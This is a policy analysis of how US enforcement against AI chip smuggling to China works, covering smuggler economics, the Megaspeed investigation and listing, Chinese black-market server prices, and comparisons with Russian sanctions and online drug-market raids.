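Detection exposed a false declaration within a year and helped bring about an October 1994 deal with the United States that froze plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. But the inspectors never got into the two sites, and outsiders never established how much plutonium North Korea had already made. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

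Computing would be harder to police than North Korea's plutonium was. Inspectors took the decisive samples inside Yongbyon before North Korea refused them further access, and satellites mainly showed where to look next. Plutonium carries physical evidence of when it was separated, but an H100 that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has recommended videos, unless it keeps a secure log. North Korea had also signed a treaty that gave the agency grounds to request access, whereas China has accepted no comparable duty for its data centres.

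The other difference is time. The agency referred the case to the Security Council 51 days after its request, and the United States took another 18 months to negotiate the freeze. A freeze was still useful because the reactor and most of its fuel remained at Yongbyon. By contrast, a site with 70,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 42 days, and its operator could then copy the finished model to a portable drive.

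## Whether enforcement in bursts interrupts supply

Police raid offices, prosecutors unseal an indictment or BIS adds names to the Entity List, and months may pass before the next public action. This enforcement is episodic, whereas location checks could provide continuous monitoring. Smugglers who are still free can wait, raise their prices or change their route, depending largely on how much money they stand to make.

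### When smuggling pays

Suppose a smuggler buys a server for C and can resell it in China at a markup m, for (1 + m)C. If the server arrives, he earns mC. If officials seize it, he loses the C he paid and also pays a fine F. With a chance p of seizure, he can expect to make money as long as

(1 − p) × mC > p × (C + F),

which rearranges to

p < mC ÷ ((1 + m)C + F).

With a 50% markup and no fine, a smuggler breaks even if he loses one third of his servers (0.5 ÷ 1.5), so he still profits if he loses one in four. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips could resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, though the cases in its list vary more than that. The price of one set of chips rose from about $180 million to $230 million, a markup of 28%, and that of another rose from about $50 million to $103 million.

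| Markup | Highest bearable chance of loss, no fine | With a fine of three times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 15% | 4% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 400% | 80% | 50% |

A crackdown changes every term, but for different lengths of time. The chance of loss, p, rises while agents watch a route and falls when they move on or the smuggler finds another, which may take only weeks. C rises if sellers start asking harder questions, because the smuggler then needs a convincing office, a lease and perhaps a middleman. C can stay high for years if sellers keep asking. F rises with longer sentences and larger fines, but only for people whom the United States or a cooperating government can arrest. For a shell company's owner who never leaves China, F may be close to zero.

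When a crackdown reduces the number of chips reaching China, their price there rises. The higher markup compensates smugglers for the extra risk, so eventually new ones join or old ones return, which weakens the crackdown's effect.

The formula also assumes that officials catch the server in transit. Often they reconstruct the shipment months later, after the smuggler has been paid, so he loses only the fine and the condition becomes p < mC ÷ F. Seizures therefore matter most for smugglers whom nobody can arrest, while prosecutions matter most for those with a home and bank account in California.

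Whether bursts do better than steady enforcement depends on the markup. If officials can intercept an average of 20% of shipments over a year, they can hold the risk at 20% throughout, or raise it to 50% for three months and let it drop to 10% for the other nine. A smuggler with an 18% markup stops when the risk exceeds 15%, so steady enforcement stops him all year, while the burst stops him for only three months.

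A smuggler with a 50% markup would ship all year under steady enforcement and lose a fifth of his servers. Under enforcement in bursts, he would stop shipping for a quarter of the year and lose a tenth of what he ships in the quiet months. If he never makes up the missed shipments, about a third of the year's planned supply fails to arrive. If he postpones them until the quiet months, only a tenth fails to arrive, half as much as under steady enforcement. So when the trade is profitable, a burst can reduce supply more than steady enforcement does, provided that the smuggler never makes up the missed shipments.

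### Stopping deliveries and wearing out the stock

A burst of enforcement reduces the flow of chips into China, but the chips already there keep running. Stopping deliveries for three months removes at most a quarter of a year's inflow. By Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, that would have been about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 6% of the about 1.9 million that Chinese companies had at the end of that year.

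A delay costs the buyers much less. If every missing chip arrives as soon as the three months are over, the average chip is six or seven weeks late. The buyers lose about

120,000 × 0.125 years = 15,000 H100-years

of computing, under 1% of what the whole Chinese stock can do in a year. An individual company may suffer more than this average suggests, because a training run cannot start at full scale until the last servers are in place.

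Chip failures reduce the stock of smuggled chips slowly. Meta traced more than half of the 419 interruptions in its Llama 3 training run to the chips or their memory. That works out to roughly one fault a year for every ten chips, and restarting the machine or reseating a part fixes many of them. If 5% of smuggled chips failed permanently each year, a stock of 660,000 would lose 33,000. Smugglers could replace those in less than a month at the 2025 rate.

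Nvidia provides no support or repairs for restricted products, its spokesman told Maruccia in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties* points out that an Entity List designation can also cut a company off from American spare parts, software updates and intellectual property licences. But independent workshops have filled some of the gap. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing banned Nvidia chips, and one said it could handle up to 500 a month. These workshops can take parts from dead servers. They will probably find it harder to maintain the newest systems, which combine 72 chips, liquid cooling and special networking in one rack.

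Old chips also keep their value when new ones are scarce. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that five-year-old servers with A100 chips had tripled in price by June 2026, to as much as $82,000. Buyers were also repurposing gaming processors for AI. A company that bids up the price of five-year-old machines still has computing power, but it falls further behind competitors who can buy the latest chips the longer the shortage lasts.

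### Megaspeed and the speed of enforcement

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find, is a useful test of how fast officials can act once they suspect a large buyer.

- 2024: the US Commerce Department opened an investigation after its monitoring systems picked up signs of possible diversion, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.
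- May 2025: investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company.
- June 2025: BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out their on-site check, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list. MeriTalk reports that the Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.
- Early 2026: at the FBI's request, Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary. Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, reports that they found no Nvidia chips, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the hardware there.
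- 17 November 2026: the two departments published this history in a joint statement that announced no charges.
- 23 November 2026: Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List.

NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* notes that prosecutors had still not charged the company after the listing. As of early December 2026, they have announced no charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

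Nvidia's refusal to sell was probably the most important step, and it came 17 months before the listing. It required no trial or government committee vote. But Nvidia acted only after investigators had asked for its records, at least five months into the investigation. Megaspeed also bought from Aivres, a server maker, so the refusal would have worked only if Nvidia's partners also refused. According to Outlook India, Nvidia's public directory still named Megaspeed as an official cloud partner in November 2026.

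Chips kept reaching people close to Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report, describes Chinese loan filings that list restricted Nvidia hardware at a data centre in Shanghai. Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, has ties to several of the site's investors. The hardware includes one GB300 rack, which holds 72 chips of a generation that Nvidia began shipping only in September 2025, so someone must have delivered it after the check in Singapore and after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted the equipment. Shanghai Shuoyao, the firm that pledged the rack, calls itself an ordinary service provider to Megaspeed.

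The need to protect a criminal investigation only weakly justifies the delay in listing Megaspeed. A public listing can prompt a suspect to destroy records before investigators have the stronger evidence that a criminal case requires, but the visit and Nvidia's refusal had already warned Megaspeed in June 2025. The delay was also part of a wider pause. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce had added no one to the list since October 2025. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the government was holding back more than 100 other names, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

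#### What the listing added

Chris McGuire, the former official who had also criticised BIS over the headquarters test, argued that the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia chips. TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan, and Commerce had left out "Footnote 4", a label that extends an entry on the list to certain foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that the worldwide foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips. The listing moves BIS from reviewing applications case by case to presuming denial. The Tom's Hardware argument seems right for the most powerful chips, but McGuire's objection still applies to weaker ones made abroad.

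The listing had a faster effect on the companies that house Megaspeed's servers. A day later, Malaysia's government advised data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven firms, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports that DayOne, a Singaporean data centre company hoping to sell shares in the United States, that day began telling its lenders it would end its contracts with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, within 90 days. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February because of the investigation alone. American banks that had lent to Bridge then tightened their loan documents.

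Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts from DayOne, enough to run about 10,000 B300 chips, not counting the power for cooling. A landlord that ends a lease does not confiscate the tenant's machines, so Speedmatrix will have to move any servers it has there. Servers are easiest to divert in transit. Malaysian officials could reduce that risk by recording the serial numbers before the servers leave and checking them at the new site.

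### Whether smugglers changed routes

Malaysia and Thailand appeared as transit countries in several large cases after Singapore's police raids of February 2025, but the dates do not fit well with the raids having pushed the trade there. The Super Micro defendants had allegedly been using a Thai buyer since 2024, and the servers in the Singaporean fraud case had gone on to Malaysia before anyone was arrested.

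Import figures cannot settle the question either, because rentals to Chinese customers and the rush to ship before the AI Diffusion Rule's May 2025 compliance date also raised imports.

Individual shipments are better evidence. In May 2025, three months after the Singapore raids, a company called Shanghai Kezhan received $11 million of goods by air from Malaysia. Bloomberg found that the customs document described them as "storage chassis", but that they cost $264,108 each and carried the product code for computing servers. At that price, which is typical of servers with H100 or H200 chips, the shipment contained about 42 machines. The shipment shows that the Malaysian route was open, but not that anyone had moved to it from Singapore.

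Malaysia's customs department made the clearest official statement about displacement when it said that the syndicate behind the 72 servers seized in June 2026 had picked the country to avoid restrictions on a direct route. In the Taiwanese case, the accused allegedly planned to send the last 56 servers through Japan. Smugglers can evidently change countries, but Dennis found the same combination of shell companies and false paperwork in all four American cases he examined, so they had apparently not needed to change their methods much.

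### Black-market prices in China

Prices are the best evidence that enforcement has made chips scarcer. In an April 2026 Reuters report, published in The Standard as *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, four people in the industry said that prices had been climbing since early in the year and rose sharply after the March indictment in the Super Micro case. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* reports later figures that traders gave the Financial Times. Ferreira's (2026) *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* gives the highest prices, from the end of November.

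| Time | Price of a B300 server in China | Price in the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan ($590,000) | About $500,000 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | About $550,000 | The Standard |
| Mid-2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $400,000 | Thubron |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | A fifth to a sixth of that | Ferreira |

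In late 2025 the markup was only about 18%, so a smuggler who faced no fine could break even with a 15% chance of losing a shipment. At five times the American price, he could break even with an 80% chance. The November figure is the top of a range of asking prices, and a dealer who asks $3.4 million may not sell many servers. Even half that price would leave a very large margin.

A worldwide shortage can explain only a little of the increase up to April, since the American price rose by 10% while the Chinese price rose by 75%. Demand within China could explain much more. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of the world's token use had grown from 5% to 32% in a year. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported token use six or seven times higher in February and March than in December. Buyers were also unsure whether licensed H200s would arrive, which made smuggled B300s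 more attractive. James says a customs freeze also contributed to the increases in June.

The timing still favours an effect from enforcement, because the four sources, who deal in these machines, all linked the scarcity to pressure on the grey market. But there are no figures for the number of servers sold. Prices should have risen either way, but sales should have fallen if enforcement cut supply and risen if demand grew. Epoch AI's estimates stop at the end of 2025, though it says the disruption of several large operations may have reduced the flow since then.

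Smaller buyers are affected too. Thubron reports that the price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that start-ups like for its large memory, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000. Other companies gave up on buying and looked for servers to rent inside China, at up to 190,000 yuan a month. At that rent, an owner who bought a B300 server for 7 million yuan would recover the price in about three years, compared with 21 months at the old price of 4 million.

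### What the enforcement totals measure

According to Business Today, the November joint statement put the number of people charged with smuggling chips since President Trump returned to office in January 2025 at 17, in six investigations involving chips worth billions of dollars in total. Several of the defendants are awaiting trial or out of reach. By comparison, American newspapers had found between 70 and 100 dealers in restricted chips in China in 2024 alone.

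The number of people charged rises when smuggling increases and also when investigators get better at finding it. A broker who moved 400 old chips adds as much to the count as the co-founder of a company accused of helping to divert tens of thousands. Since two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the chips Epoch AI documented, the size of the operations that prosecutors break up matters much more than the number of people they charge.

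The Commerce Department also claims that penalties in export control cases are 18 times as high as under the Biden administration. This is hard to reconcile with the $300 million that BIS imposed on the disk maker Seagate in 2023 for selling drives to Huawei, because 18 times that penalty alone would be $5.4 billion. The department may be comparing averages or particular kinds of case, but Business Today's account does not explain the calculation. Penalties on large American firms are also weak evidence of how enforcement affects smugglers, who rarely have hundreds of millions of dollars that a US court can reach.

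### Chips for Russia after 2022

Russia provides a longer record of what happens after a sudden cut in supply. The United States, the European Union and their allies restricted chip sales to Russia within days of its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Direct deliveries collapsed, but traders soon found ways around the restrictions. According to a BIS document that the New York Times described in April 2023, Armenia imported 515% more chips and processors from the United States in 2022 than in 2021 and sent 97% of them on to Russia.

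By 2023 Russia had recovered most of its supply in dollar terms. The KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, calculated that Russian imports of goods with battlefield uses from January to October 2023 were worth only 10% less than before the sanctions. China and Hong Kong had become the main route.

But Russia paid more for these goods. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the prices of controlled goods exported from China to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other destinations. Because prices rose, the dollar value of Russia's imports understates how much the quantity fell. If prices had risen by half by 2023, imports worth 10% less would have contained 40% fewer goods.

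Russia's experience is a useful guide to AI chip controls mainly for the order of events. A broad ban stopped the old route at once, new routes opened within months, and the higher cost remained. AI chip supply probably would not recover as quickly. Russia mostly needed cheap, common chips that thousands of distributors stock and that are small enough to carry hundreds in a suitcase. A buyer of AI servers needs hundreds of identical machines from a few manufacturers, and a GB300 rack weighs more than 1,500 kilograms. Russia's suppliers also faced broad sanctions and constant new listings, so its experience does not isolate the effect of a single burst of enforcement.

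### Police raids on online drug markets

Researchers have measured the effect of a single burst of enforcement more directly in the online drug trade. In Operation Onymous, on 5 November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed several anonymous drug marketplaces and arrested 17 people. In *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) compared five marketplaces, three of which the police had closed, over the 41 weeks up to the operation and the 21 weeks after it.

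The number of active dealers fell, then recovered almost completely within about a month. The number of new dealers took two months to recover. Sales, which the researchers estimated from customer review counts, declined for about nine weeks and then grew past their old level, mostly on one of the surviving markets. During the decline, buyers concentrated their purchases on fewer dealers, presumably those they trusted.

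Prices did not rise after the operation, and the average weekly change stayed below 2%. Economists often treat enforcement as a tax on dealers, who charge customers more to make up for the added risk. In this case, the surviving markets apparently had enough stock left that no dealer could charge more.

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni could trace only 6% to 8% of the dealers from the closed markets to the two survivors. The others may have changed their names, gone to smaller sites, sold drugs in person or stopped, though Chua (2021) cites the study as evidence that such closures displaced buyers and sellers more than they deterred them. The program that collected the data missed many pages and sometimes collected nothing for a week, so the researchers did not attempt formal statistical tests. The market had also been growing quickly before the raids, so even when it returned to its old level, it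 may have been smaller than it would have been without them.

The brief effect fits most research on street dealing. *Like aspirin for arthritis*, a study of what users of online drug markets think about police action, notes that many studies have found crackdowns rarely prevent street drug crime in the long term.

Chip smuggling differs because only a few people can persuade a server maker to ship a thousand machines, whereas anyone can open a seller's account and post small packages. The price of a B300 server in China nearly doubled after enforcement increased, and it was still rising eight months after the Super Micro indictment. Neither fits a market that replaces its suppliers in two months. Those eight months include more than one burst of enforcement, so the remote access rule and the Megaspeed listing may also have raised the November prices.

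Décary-Hétu and Giommoni recommend targeting the few dealers who make most of the sales and damaging trust between buyers and sellers. Dutch police did something similar in 2017, when they secretly ran Hansa, then the second-largest drug market, for several weeks and collected information on its users before closing it. The chip trade may be more vulnerable to this approach because its sales are so concentrated and so large, and a buyer who has to pay $50 million before delivery has good reason to worry that the broker works for the FBI.

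### Cutting off rented computing power

A cloud provider can close a customer's account in minutes, wherever the customer is. A burst of enforcement against rentals therefore takes away computing power that the customer is already using, whereas a raid on smugglers cannot remove chips already installed in Shenzhen. The provider keeps its chips and can rent them to someone else.

The customer can leave almost as quickly. Engineers normally save copies of a model many times during training, so they might lose a few hours of work if their access is suddenly cut off. They can transfer the latest copy and the training data to another provider in a day or two. If finding a new cluster takes two weeks, a 90-day training run ends about 16% late.

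The hard part of replacing lost computing power is finding available chips. A customer that used 100 chips will probably find as many elsewhere within days, but one that used 30,000 may have to wait for a provider to build more capacity. Citing records that Reuters obtained, Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* describes a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, for 615 computing systems. At $3.4 million each, the systems are probably 72-chip racks, which would make about 44,000 chips. Few providers could replace that order at short notice. The records do not identify who used the computing power or show that any hardware went to China. Alibaba says that Apex, which is now also on the Entity List, never diverted restricted chips.

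Advance notice makes it much easier for customers to switch providers. Data centres that serve Chinese companies above the remote access threshold have until February 2027 to get a licence, and those companies can spend that time looking for another provider. Cutting off access suddenly would interrupt more training, but it would also break contracts with customers who might be doing nothing illegal.

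### Higher costs or a stronger Chinese industry

Supporters of enforcement argue that it can be worthwhile without stopping every chip, and the price increases are their best evidence. In April 2026, $1 billion could buy about 1,800 B300 servers at the American price or 1,000 at the Chinese price. At $3.4 million each, it would buy fewer than 300. Reuters also reported that many Chinese technology companies avoid owning smuggled Nvidia hardware for fear of American sanctions, which limits sales to some of the richest buyers.

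Enforcement may limit the size of projects even more than their number. The Shanghai site linked to Alice Huang is supposed to hold as many as 800,000 servers, but the loan filings Bloomberg reviewed disclose only a small fraction of that. The filings cover only equipment companies pledged as collateral, so the real total is certainly higher. Still, smuggling 800,000 servers would take about 80 operations the size of the alleged Super Micro one, and that much traffic would be very hard to keep secret.

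Critics reply that enforcement redirects the money to dealers on new routes, companies that rent out computing abroad, and Huawei. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports that some of China's biggest technology companies were scrambling for Huawei chips after a new AI model suggested that the chips could perform very well. Jensen Huang has argued that China has so much green energy that its companies could get by with larger numbers of less efficient chips. If that is right, a crackdown on smuggling gives Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia's resellers. Those sales help pay for better chips, and a company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia.

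Enforcement can both hurt Chinese buyers and help Huawei. It hurts buyers immediately, but Huawei's gain takes longer because its output depends on how many working chips SMIC can produce and how much high-bandwidth memory is available. When Huawei can already sell everything it makes, an extra customer raises its prices and profits, but it can't supply more chips until the factories are expanded. Nvidia still had about 55% of the Chinese market in April 2026, according to the Reuters report.

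It is also hard to say how much of the switch to Chinese chips is due to enforcement. Beijing has told companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, controls imports of the H200 and promotes domestic chips, and it would probably have done so even if American officials had never arrested a smuggler. The broader export controls have also given Chinese companies a reason to support local suppliers since 2022. Breaking up smuggling rings adds to that incentive, but the rings supplied perhaps a third of China's AI computing power, so Chinese companies would have needed Huawei even if every smuggled shipment had arrived.
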